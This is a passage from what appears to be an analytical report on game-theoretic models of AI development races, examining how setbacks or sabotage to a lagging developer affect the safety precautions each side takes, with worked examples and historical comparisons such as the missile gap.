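| 18% | The leader deploys partly and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both deploy fully | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both deploy fully throughout | 17.1% |

Once both players deploy fully, further improvements reduce the risk. But δ0 can't fall below δ1, which stays at 5% in this example, and even at that limit the overall risk would be 5.4%, higher than it was when the most powerful version was too dangerous to use.

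Stafford and colleagues prove such a result (Proposition 1) for the tie state, provided that δ1 is low enough and σ1 is in a middle range. For the gap state, they rely on numerical calculations.

The same thing can happen after a setback. In the worked example with *e* at 0.7, the laggard waits and the overall risk is 6.7%. If someone reduces the risk of full deployment from 11% to 9%, the laggard starts to deploy and the overall risk rises to 34%. At *e* = 0.9 the laggard was already deploying, so the same improvement makes the race safer. Safety assistance is therefore most clearly useful to a developer that is already reckless, and a small amount may do harm if the developer is only just holding back.

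A full reversal, in which a safety breakthrough increases total risk, would probably be rare in practice. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore a related model, by Stafford, Trager, Dafoe and two others, in which companies choose how much performance to seek and how much risk to accept. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can cancel out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But total risk increases only under restrictive assumptions about how the breakthrough works and how the winner emerges, and the group thinks such an increase is highly unlikely in reality.

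In Gan's model, where companies can adjust their speed gradually, they respond to better safety research by speeding up, which cancels part of the benefit. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tries, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

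The sharp reversals in Stafford and colleagues' model depend heavily on its few, widely spaced options. A laggard at level 1 can only deploy at the limit of its knowledge or do nothing, so it can't take slightly more risk when its technology becomes slightly safer. Most real developers have intermediate choices, so it is better to expect by default that only part of the safety benefit will be lost. A reversal is more plausible when the decision is all or nothing, such as whether to field a weapon.

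### How much depends on the assumptions

The players in this model can't change how fast they learn. This matters because the laggard's choice depends on its chance of winning if it waits. If α were 0.25 instead of 0.01 in the worked example, that chance would be 15% instead of 2.5%, and the laggard would need an enmity of about 0.94, up from 0.79, to prefer deploying.

If the attack also stopped the victim from learning while its rival kept advancing, the rival could wait for level 3, the victim would expect exactly −*e*, and the threshold would drop back to 0.79. An attack that takes away the means of recovery is therefore more likely to provoke a gamble than one that sets the victim back a level of knowledge but leaves it able to regain that level. By the same reasoning, a developer that can narrow the gap by working harder, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, has less need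 to deploy early. Leaving out effort probably makes early deployment look more likely than it is, at least for a victim with resources in reserve.

The model also assigns no cost to effort. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that if competing became expensive enough, a state might deploy a risky technology just to end the race. They expect this to be rare because states can usually turn to other technologies, and Stafford and colleagues find it hard to name a historical case in which research alone imposed unsustainable costs. An attack could create such a case by making each further month of research more expensive.

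Waiting costs nothing in this model, so no player has a reason to leave the race. A laggard that "gives up" only stops deploying; it keeps learning and will deploy if it catches up. The model can therefore distinguish gambling from continuing to learn without deploying, but it cannot show when a laggard would quit, because that would require a cost of staying in. Stafford and colleagues expect that in a race where the laggard could quit, corner-cutting would be worst around when it was about to quit.

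Waiting has value because of another assumption, that a player's technology becomes safer as the player learns. In Tan's model, holding back does nothing to reduce the shared harm, so there is a range of conditions, called the "suicide region", in which developers deploy even though the expected result is a loss. This region grows as disaster becomes worse. Tan's model would be the better guide if the laggard believed that the leader's system was going to fail anyway.

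Which equilibrium the players are in can matter as much as any of these inputs. Stafford and colleagues always report the one with the lowest disaster risk. In the worked example, once *e* is above about 0.97, the tie state has a second equilibrium in which both players deploy fully because each expects the other to. At *e* = 0.98, the risk in the tie state is 6.8% in the careful equilibrium and 42.9% in the reckless one. After a setback it is about 41% or 42%. Sabotage therefore raises the risk about sixfold if the players were in the careful equilibrium, but lowers it very slightly if they were in the reckless one.

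Other models have the same ambiguity. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of disaster risk in which unrestrained racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms with intermediate trust, meaning moderate confidence that their rival is rational, may either stop at once or race until disaster is certain. The results for the least risky equilibrium apply best to rivals that were visibly holding back before the attack. If both were already deploying whatever they could, a setback could do little to make them less restrained.

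### Widening a gap on purpose

Taken literally, the model gives outsiders two ways to deal with a laggard that is about to gamble. They can help it catch up, so that it can compete without being reckless, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. Stafford and colleagues prefer to use the model to identify dangerous moments in a race. The worked example supports their caution, because a difference in enmity that no intelligence service could detect can determine whether a wider gap leaves the risk almost unchanged or multiplies it by six.

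A companion paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), studies an alternative that relies on the gap between leader and laggard without widening it. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The idea comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

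Paying the rival to stay out would often fail, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once the rival was too far behind to resume the race. The rival would foresee this and refuse. Sharing knowledge works because it keeps the rival close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the agreement, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep it.

The size of the gap therefore matters. When the rewards of winning are high, Stafford and Trager find that rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. If smaller advances along the way are also valuable, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Sabotage isn't part of their model either, but it could push a laggard out of that range. The leader would then have less reason to offer a bargain just when a hostile laggard had the most reason to deploy whatever it had left.

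## Choosing how much safety to give up when the gap is known or hidden

Stafford and colleagues assume that both players can see how far apart they are, and that a laggard at the lowest level can only deploy or hold back. In the older model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer can give up any amount of safety, and its choice depends on what the developers know about each other's capabilities. That knowledge matters for sabotage because some attacks are obvious to everyone while others go unnoticed for months. In the Armstrong model, the same loss of capability can make a laggard more careful, less careful or no different, depending on who knows about the loss.

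As before, the developer with the higher *c* − *s* (capability minus safety) builds the AI, which works with probability *s*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the expected payoffs as *s* for the winner and (1 − *e*)*s* for the loser, where *s* is the winner's safety level in both cases.

The model draws each developer's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is high, skill usually decides the race, because precautions can lower a developer's score by at most 1 point. When μ is close to 0, the outcome depends almost entirely on who cuts more corners, and the developers take almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for any number of developers, but two are enough here.

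### Public information

Suppose both developers know both capabilities, and the leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − gap, so winning would be worth slightly less than *s* − gap to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays if *s* − gap is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* being greater than gap/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, which gives the rule mentioned earlier:

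leader's safety = gap/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

At that level, the laggard is indifferent between overtaking and losing. Armstrong and colleagues don't give the laggard's safety level, but Emery-Xu and colleagues derive it as (1 − *e*) times the leader's. This gives the two developers equal scores, and the more capable one wins the tie. The laggard must stay that close in equilibrium because otherwise the leader could take more precautions and still win.

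If *e* = 0.8, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the laggard's is 0.7, then the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the laggard's is 0.05. If a setback reduces the laggard's capability to 0.3, the gap grows to 0.6, the leader's safety level rises to 0.75 and the laggard's rises to 0.15.

The laggard becomes more careful because losing is now less bad. The leader's AI works 75% of the time instead of 25%, so defeat is worth 0.15 to the laggard instead of 0.05. The laggard won't rush out a system that is worth less to it than defeat. It is still very reckless, though, with a safety level that never rises above 0.2 at this level of enmity, however wide the gap.

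Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers a case in which the final work on controlling an AI takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A leader with a large enough lead can stop to do this work, but in a close race, a team that stopped would lose the lead to someone less careful.

The Subversion case of Roussel and colleagues, in which only the laggard races, comes from changing this model in two ways. Each state's choice is all or nothing, and a disaster can be worse than any defeat. Without these changes, the leader gives up just enough safety to stop the laggard from overtaking, but a leader that can only pause or race can't do that. A wider gap may then make the leader careful without making the laggard careful too.

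### Private information

Now suppose that each developer knows its own capability, but knows only that its rival's lies between 0 and μ. Armstrong and colleagues look for a rule that is best for each developer when the other also follows it. Suppose the rule is to take precautions in proportion to capability, *s* = *kc*. The more capable developer then always wins, so a developer with capability *c* wins with probability *c*/μ. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

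- **Loss:** When it wins, its AI is less likely to work by ε. Since it wins with probability *c*/μ, it expects to lose ε*c*/μ.
- **Gain:** Its score rises by ε. Under the rule, a rival's score rises by 1 − *k* for each unit of capability, so the developer now beats rivals that are up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capable than it is. This adds ε/((1 − *k*)μ) to its chance of winning. Beating such a rival instead of losing to it is worth *es*, or *ekc*.

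In equilibrium the loss and the gain are equal. Both *c* and μ cancel, which leaves *ek* = 1 − *k*, so *k* is 1/(1 + *e*) and

safety = own capability/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

At *e* = 1, this is the same problem as a sealed-bid auction. The score is the bid, and safety is the profit the bidder keeps if it wins. With two bidders and evenly spread values, each bids half of what the prize is worth to it.

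The setback now has the opposite effect on the laggard, lowering its safety level from 0.39 to 0.17. Precautions benefit a developer only when it wins, and a weak developer seldom wins, so it loses little by cutting them. The leader doesn't know about the setback, so its level stays at 0.5.

### No information

If neither developer knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. A small cut of ε costs a developer ε/2. It also raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *es*. Setting the two equal gives

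safety = μ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.8, both developers choose 0.625. A setback doesn't change this, because the victim doesn't know it has become weaker.

| | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | 0.25 → 0.75 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 75% → 25% |
| Private information | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.17 | 50% → 50% |
| No information | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.63 → 0.63 | 37.5% → 37.5% |

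The leader wins in every row, so the risk in the last column depends only on the leader's precautions. With private information, the laggard gives up more than half its precautions, but the risk in this race doesn't change. The laggard's choice would matter against a weaker rival. If the rival's capability were 0.2, the laggard would win even after the setback, and the risk of disaster would be 83%, compared with 61% without the setback.

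### Which case fits which attack

A strike on a datacentre is harder to hide than a cyberattack or tampering with a training run, so it comes closer to the public case. But for information to be public, each side must also know how capable the other was before and after the strike. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate the public case with open demonstrations, such as the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, and with spying so effective that nobody can keep a secret. Barnett and Scher argue that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work. States in a stable standoff would therefore be fairly close to the public case.

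That is reassuring only if the attack changes the gap without also raising the victim's enmity. In the example, if the victim's enmity rises from 0.8 to above about 0.92, it takes fewer precautions than before the attack, even though everything is public. The leader is still more careful than before the attack, with a safety level of about 0.65.

The private case assumes that the victim knows about its loss but the rival's beliefs don't change. This fits an accident the victim keeps quiet, such as a fire or a failed training run, or an attack by a third party. It doesn't fit an attack by the rival, since the rival knows that it attacked.

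An illustration, not a published result, shows what difference this makes. Suppose both developers know that the attack cut the victim's capability to three-sevenths of its earlier level, here from 0.7 to 0.3, but the attacker doesn't know the starting level. When enmity is *e* = 1, where an exact solution is available, the victim's safety falls from 0.35 to 0.15 if the rival knows nothing about the attack, and to 0.13 if the rival carried it out. In the second case, however, the attacker knows it has less to fear and raises its own safety from 0.45 to 0.61, which lowers the risk in this race from 55% to 39%.

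An attacker that can't tell how much damage it did may not raise its safety level at all. If the leader in the public example assumed its attack had failed, it would stay at a safety level of 0.25, and the risk would stay at 75%. If it assumed a gap of 0.6 when the attack had failed, it would choose 0.75, and the undamaged laggard could then win with a safety level of just under 0.55. A reader's comment on the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* makes the underlying point that a clear lead improves safety only if the leader knows it has one.

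Hidden tampering puts the victim in the no-information case, at least about its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower bound, because a real state usually has some idea of how to build the technology. But a developer could be badly wrong about its own position if an intruder has altered its training data or test results. It would carry on as before, while an attacker that knew the tampering had worked could be more careful. With *e* back at 0.8 and the same three-sevenths assumption, the attacker would raise its safety from 0.63 to 0.77 while the victim stayed at 0.63.

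The victim reacts when it discovers the damage. Suppose a third party did the tampering, so the rival's safety level is still 0.63, and the victim then measures its own capability accurately. Its best safety level is 0.53 if it finds that its capability is 0.3, compared with 0.73 if it finds 0.7. An audit can therefore make a developer less careful months after the attack, even if nothing new has happened to its systems. If the rival did the tampering and has already raised its safety level to 0.77, a victim that finds its capability is 0.3 lowers its own safety level only to 0.61, because losing to a more careful leader is less harmful.

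### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the capabilities the developers might have. At *e* = 0.8 and μ = 1, their formulas give a 37.5% risk of disaster with no information, 63% with private information and 59% with public information. The risk is lowest with no information because a developer that doesn't know where it stands expects to win half the time, so it has a lot to lose by being careless. Developers lose this restraint if they learn that they are weak (with private information) or close together (with public information).

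According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The paper's results are weaker, because although no information is always at least as safe as private or public information, private information can be safer or more dangerous than public information. At *e* = 0.8, public information is more dangerous than private information only if μ is above about 1.54. At μ = 2, for instance, the risk is zero with no information, 27% with private information and 35% with public information.

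Armstrong and colleagues explain why the order changes. With private information, a dangerous outcome requires both developers to be weak, because otherwise the stronger one wins and is fairly careful. With public information, the two only need to be close in capability. As μ grows, capabilities spread out, and the chance that both developers are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

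The developers would be better off with no information about their capabilities. Using the formula of Bova and colleagues for the average payoff, each expects 0.375 with no information, 0.22 with private information and 0.25 with public information. But each would gain by secretly measuring its own capability, so they can't easily stay ignorant. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games with a similar problem, in which the defender is worse off with an informed AI than with no AI. Committing the AI in advance to uninformative messages would remove the harm, but without such a commitment its silence isn't credible. The paper links this to Thomas Schelling's 1960 point that information can have negative value in strategic situations.

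A saboteur usually learns about its target, because it has to find out what to hit and may look around once inside. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to argue that spying probably makes an AI race more dangerous, because it tends to increase enmity, reveal rivals' progress and shrink the leader's advantage. An attack on a laggard differs in the last of these effects, because it widens the leader's advantage.

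It also matters what the information is about. Stolen techniques help a rival narrow the gap, whereas news about a project's achievements only shows how large the gap is. Bostrom makes a similar distinction and is more worried about openness in science and code late in the race than about openness in capabilities. He thinks openness in capabilities might intensify a race in some models but would also help governments and others prepare.

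Ignorance may not be safer in practice. In a forum summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI labs regularly published their capabilities results and still invested a good deal in safety, contrary to what this model predicts. They also get a different result about information when they add luck to the race.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder in a race where firms can respond to each other over time. A firm that can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain by breaking a mutual slowdown. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no slowdown to break, because each developer chooses only once. The 2016 journal version of their paper adds the condition that the results would have to hold up in more realistic models.

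### No exit, no time and no luck

The laggard in this model can take no precautions or all of them, but it can't leave the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same assumption in their extension, but note that a developer that had to pay for its research might do best to stay out.

The model's payoffs still give some idea of what a laggard would do if it could quit. If it left for good and the leader knew it, the leader would take every precaution, and the laggard would get 1 − *e*, which is 0.2 in the example. Continuing with μ = 1 and comparing this with the payoff from staying in gives:

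| | Staying in, before the setback | Staying in, after the setback | Quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Private information | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| No information | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.20 |

With public information, the laggard would want to quit even before the setback, since it is certain to lose and staying only forces the leader to hurry. With private information, it would prefer to stay before the setback and to quit after it. So the developer that cuts its safety to 0.17 in the original model might quit instead if it could.

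But a laggard that quit would have to be unable to come back. Once the leader was taking every precaution, a laggard with a capability of 0.3 could return, win with a safety level of just under 0.4 and get twice what it got by quitting. The leader would expect this and might not take every precaution in the first place.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams, which makes it easier to study a setback that removes one of several developers. At *e* = 0.8 and μ = 1, going from three teams to two reduces the average risk from 58% to 37.5% with no information, from 71% to 63% with private information and from 69% to 59% with public information. With private information, removing a team can instead increase the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners, which at this enmity means a μ above about 4.1. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner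 is more likely to be weak with two teams than with three.

Because the models leave out time, a laggard can't wait, recover or change its mind when it sees what the leader does. The predictions may therefore describe where the developers end up after adjusting to the loss, but not what the developer that suffered it does in the first weeks.

The absence of luck has a larger effect on the public case, where the laggard is certain to lose. A real laggard might still win because its rival makes a mistake or its own researchers find something unexpected. That chance would give it its own reason to gamble, and its lack of precautions could cause the disaster directly.

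## Allowing for luck, secrecy and danger from the loser's own system

Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. They call a developer's capability minus its safety level its performance, and the developer with the higher performance no longer wins for certain. Each developer's chance is

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × performance lead)),

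where the lead is negative for the developer that is behind and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the model turns back into the one without luck.

If the laggard's performance is 0.2 below the leader's, its chance of winning is 27% when *m* is 5, 12% when *m* is 10 and 2% when *m* is 20. If a setback widens the gap to 0.6 and neither developer changes its precautions, the laggard's chance falls to 5% when *m* is 5 and to about 0.25% when *m* is 10.

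Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when developers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that test, a race to train larger versions of known AI systems would be quite decisive, unlike a race that depends on an undiscovered method. They admit that *m* is hard to measure and suggest estimating it from developers' own statements about how certain they are of progress.

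### A known setback when the laggard can still win

Take the case where both capabilities are public. A developer with chance *P* of winning that cuts its safety by a small amount ε loses ε*P*, because its system is less likely to work if it wins. The cut also raises its chance of winning by about *mP*(1 − *P*)ε, and each extra win is worth its own safety level minus (1 − *e*) times its rival's. In equilibrium the loss equals the gain, so

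own safety − (1 − *e*) × rival's safety = 1/(*m* × rival's chance of winning),

unless this would put safety above 1, in which case the developer takes every precaution.

A setback has two opposing effects on how careful the laggard is. It makes the leader more likely to win, which lowers the right-hand side and makes the laggard less careful, since it seldom benefits from its own precautions. But it also makes the leader more careful, so losing is less bad and the laggard has less reason to rush. Which effect is stronger depends on *m*.

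The next table shows the solutions to these equations for the developers in the earlier example, where the leader's capability is 0.9, the laggard's falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and enmity is 0.8. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Decisiveness | Laggard's chance of winning | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 2 | 40% → 27% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.89 | 0% → 3% |
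| *m* = 5 | 41% → 27% | 0.58 → 0.84 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 47% → 27% |
| *m* = 10 | 33% → 16% | 0.35 → 0.69 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 70% → 38% |
| No luck | 0% → 0% | 0.25 → 0.75 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 75% → 25% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a large gap makes a race safer if everyone knows about it. The race as a whole does become safer in three of the four rows, but mostly because the leader takes more care. The laggard becomes more careful only when the race is fairly decisive. At *m* = 5 the laggard hardly changes its safety level, and after the setback it causes more than half of the expected disasters even though it wins only 27% of the time.

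A simple rule follows from the equations. Two developers that are level each choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to 1. A developer that is hopelessly far behind chooses (1 − *e*) + 1/*m*, also up to 1. Falling from level to hopeless therefore makes a developer more careful only if

*m* > (2 − *e*)/(*e*(1 − *e*)).

The threshold is 7.5 when *e* is 0.8 and about 12 when *e* is 0.9. When *e* is 1 there is no threshold, so falling behind never makes a laggard that hostile more careful.

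The size of the setback matters too. At *m* = 10 and *e* = 0.8, a small setback makes the laggard slightly more reckless and a large one makes it slightly more careful, much as in the runner comparison at the start of the report. Its safety level is 0.25 when the developers are tied, 0.22 at a gap of 0.2, 0.26 at a gap of 0.6 and close to 0.30 at very large gaps.

### Decisiveness and secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk generally rises with decisiveness (*m*). Cutting corners gains a developer little when luck decides the race, and as *m* approaches 0 everyone takes every precaution. They state the rise in risk as a general result for the no-information and private-information cases. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in the limit without luck than in a race that is all luck. In their simulations, risk rises steeply at first, then falls slightly once *m*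 is above about 20.

They see the same pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon. The United States then spent heavily on the Manhattan Project, which reached 0.4% of GDP by 1944, and went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941. Higher enmity would explain the same change, so we can't conclude from this case that decisiveness was the cause.

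Public information can be more dangerous than private information in a race without luck, but the best-known result from Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper is that this holds only in decisive races. In their example, with μ at 1.44 and *e* at 0.9, public information is riskier when *m* is above about 6 and private information is riskier below that. They conclude that governments should favour disclosure while a technology is still novel.

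The private-information formula in this comparison makes developers look too reckless. If μ is close to 0, both developers know that they are equally capable, so the public, private and no-information cases should give the same safety level. At *e* = 1, the public and no-information formulas both give 2/*m*, but the private one gives only about 1.39/*m*. This happens because the private formula applies the rule for a race without luck to the sum of capability and luck, as though a developer knew how lucky it would be before it chose its precautions.

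Solving the private case directly from the rules of the game, again as an illustration, changes the comparison:

| μ = 1.44, *e* = 0.9 | Private, published formula | Private, solved directly | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at *m* = 4 | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
| Risk at *m* = 7 | 45% | about 37% | 47% |

Public information is riskier at both values, so in this example the switch near *m* = 6 disappears. More decisive races are still generally riskier. A developer that privately knows it is weak also still takes fewer precautions than one that knows it is strong, which is the most important prediction for a laggard. But the argument that disclosure makes an undecided race safer loses its main support.

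The paper also makes a smaller error in the limit without luck. It states that public information is the riskier case there if μ exceeds ((1 + *e*)³ + *e*²)/(3*e*). Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give (1 + *e*)² in place of the cube, and the corrected condition is valid only for *e* up to about 0.62. At *e* = 0.5, public information becomes riskier when μ passes 1.67, rather than the 2.42 given by the printed condition. At the values in the paper's example, both cases carry a 49.5% risk without luck.

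### When the loser can also cause a disaster

So far, only the winner's precautions have counted. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which the loser's system can do harm, since a race often involves several risky tests. The United States, for instance, had a failed satellite launch in December 1957 before it succeeded two months later. In this extension, the chance of avoiding disaster is

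γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety,

where γ is between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 1 the loser is harmless, and at γ = 0.5 the two developers matter equally.

The risk of disaster rises as γ falls, for two reasons. The loser is usually the weaker developer, which tends to take fewer precautions. Each developer also gets less of the benefit of its own care, because part of that care protects its rival's victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with air pollution, where states have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides since 1985 because more of the benefit of cutting sulphur stays within their own borders.

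For a setback, this weakens the reassuring result in the public case. In the example at *m* = 5, giving the loser a quarter of the weight has these effects:

| | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser harmless (γ = 1) | 0.58 → 0.84 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 47% → 27% |
| Loser has a quarter of the weight (γ = 0.75) | 0.48 → 0.69 | 0.34 → 0.26 | 59% → 48% |

The setback now clearly makes the laggard less careful, and the risk falls by 11 percentage points instead of 20. An attacker that judged the danger only by the laggard's chance of winning would miss this. The laggard wins 30% of the time after the setback, but its poor precautions also add to the risk when it loses.

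Developers with almost no hope of winning are an exception. They gain nothing by rushing, and if *e* is below 1 they would prefer a rival's safe victory to a disaster that their own system helped to cause, so they take every precaution. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that this makes moderately capable developers the most dangerous. In the example, however, the laggard would switch to taking every precaution only if the gap reached about 1.1, which is further than a developer could fall behind a leader with a capability of 0.9, and at *e* = 1 it would never switch.

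The weighted average is a crude way to represent two systems. It gives the loser the same weight whether its project is almost finished or has barely started, and it would still count a developer that had shut its project down. If the loser's system is dangerous only when it is nearly complete, a setback that destroys it or delays it for years should reduce the danger by more than the formula predicts. The formula works better when the loser still has something it can deploy, such as an older model or a partly tested one.

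### Testing the model against four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, arranged by what the laggard knew and how far it trailed a capable leader.

| Case | Information | Gap | Risk according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African nuclear bomb | Private | Small | Low |
| Race for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) | Private | Large | High |
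| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

The ICBM race is the most relevant case because the United States thought it was far behind. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs. The United States responded with a rapid build-up and had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. According to the paper, it took a risky path because it believed it was behind.

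But the United States was not behind. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* dates the first operational American ICBM to September 1959 and the first Soviet one to January 1960, and counts only two deployed Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* also describes the United States as ahead, if anyone was. This doesn't refute the model, since developers act on what they believe. But American beliefs were divided. The CIA's forecast for 1960 fell from 100 Soviet missiles to 36, while the Air Force's stayed higher throughout.

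The timing is a bigger difficulty. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' figures, the United States had 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, so it built more than nine-tenths of its 1965 force after it knew it was ahead. Fear of being behind may have started the programme, but it can't explain most of the build-up.

The case doesn't fit the private-information assumption well either, because the Air Force had a specific but wrong estimate of its rival's capability. A state that confidently believes in a large gap is closer to the public-information case, where the paper predicts calm. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply in effect that Soviet boasts weren't credible enough to count as public information, but the Air Force's estimates were even more alarming than the CIA's.

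The missile scare and the American space effort were partly responses to the same events, so it is hard to attribute the first to secrecy and the second to openness. The space race is supposed to show two rivals who know that they are close. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States gave its own delayed satellite programme a higher priority and reached orbit within four months. The CIA's *HISTORY OF THE 'MISSILE GAP'* (1968) traces the missile scare to the same surge in Soviet rocketry and space flight, which began in the summer of 1957.

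South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals did not start a race in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues class the gap between South Africa and its rivals as small. But six weapons did not put South Africa close behind the United States or the Soviet Union, and the paper names no other competitor close to it. Without a close rival, South Africa might not have set off a race even if its program had been public.

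Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states such as Argentina and Brazil chose not to build nuclear weapons, though they could have. Their choice is consistent with a large, known gap discouraging a race, and North Korea fits as an exception with high enmity. But states that stay out also receive civilian nuclear technology and avoid retaliation, so the gap may have had little to do with their choice. The comparison is also limited because the model doesn't allow states to stay out, which is different from building a weapon carefully.

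None of the four cases measures precautions before and after a change in the gap. The paper treats faster development or larger arsenals as signs of risk, but a state can build 1,000 missiles without skipping a safety check if it spends more money. The model leaves out that option. The cases show that states sometimes hurry when they feel behind, but not that they become careless. None involves sabotage or a developer that suddenly lost capability it already had.

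### A publicised attack and a concealed one

The table compares open and hidden attacks for the same two developers, with *m* at 5, *e* at 0.8, μ at 1 and no danger from the loser's system. The values in the private row come from the direct solution instead of the published formula.

| What the developers know | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
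|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both capabilities | 0.58 → 0.84 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 41% → 27% | 47% → 27% |
| Only their own | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.70 → 0.49 | 41% → 21% | 22% → 24% |
| Neither capability | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 27% → 5% | 14% → 14% |

If everyone already knew both developers' capabilities, a publicised attack makes the race much safer, though the victim is about as careless as before. If only the victim knows about its loss, it cuts its precautions by almost a third, but the risk rises only slightly because the victim also becomes less likely to win. If the leader had carried out the attack and knew exactly how far the victim had fallen, it would choose a safety level of 0.88, assuming the victim stayed at 0.49, and the risk would be 22%.

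The usual case may lie between the first two rows. Rivals that keep their work secret might learn each other's position only because of the attack, which would move them from the start of the second row to the end of the first. The victim's safety level would fall from 0.70 to 0.44 and the risk would rise from 22% to 27%, so publicity would do slightly more harm than concealment. In a race without luck, the same change would cut the risk from 50% to 25%. Publicising an attack is therefore a better choice when small differences in performance decide the race, at least for these two developers.

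Rivals may also hear of an attack without knowing how much damage it did. If a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a delay, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes, rivals might not see the loss of an unreleased system for some time. The attacker might exaggerate the damage to discourage its victim, and the victim might play it down to look strong. Emery-Xu and colleagues take what each side knows as given, so their model can't predict which account people would believe.

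If hackers quietly degrade a training run, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest they might, the victim stays in the last row until it tests the system. If it then finds its capability is only 0.3, its best safety level drops from 0.86 to about 0.71, assuming its rival is still at 0.86. It would make this cut even if it blamed its own engineers rather than an attack.

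## When the laggard tries a long shot and when it quits

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, developers can't change how much luck matters or quit the race. Economists have built models of patent races and similar contests in which a competitor can choose to rely more on luck, and others in which it can quit. A gamble in these models is only a less certain way to win the prize and endangers nobody, so their predictions need adjusting before they apply to unsafe AI development.

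### Why luck helps whoever is behind

Suppose a race between two developers ends on a fixed date, and whoever has made more progress by then wins. The amount the laggard gains on the leader before that date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Its standard deviation, or spread, is 1 if the laggard uses established methods and 2 if it tries something less certain that works equally well on average. The laggard wins if it gains more than the present gap.

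| Gap | Laggard's chance, spread of 1 | Laggard's chance, spread of 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 40% | 9 |
| 1.4 | 8% | 24% | 16 |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 14 |
| 6 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

A wider spread makes very good and very bad results more likely, but the very bad ones don't reduce the laggard's chance of winning because it would have lost anyway. The leader loses whatever chance the laggard gains, so it prefers the narrow spread. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* recommends the same choices for a range of contests, but says an intermediate amount of risk is sometimes best for a contestant that is neither weak nor strong.

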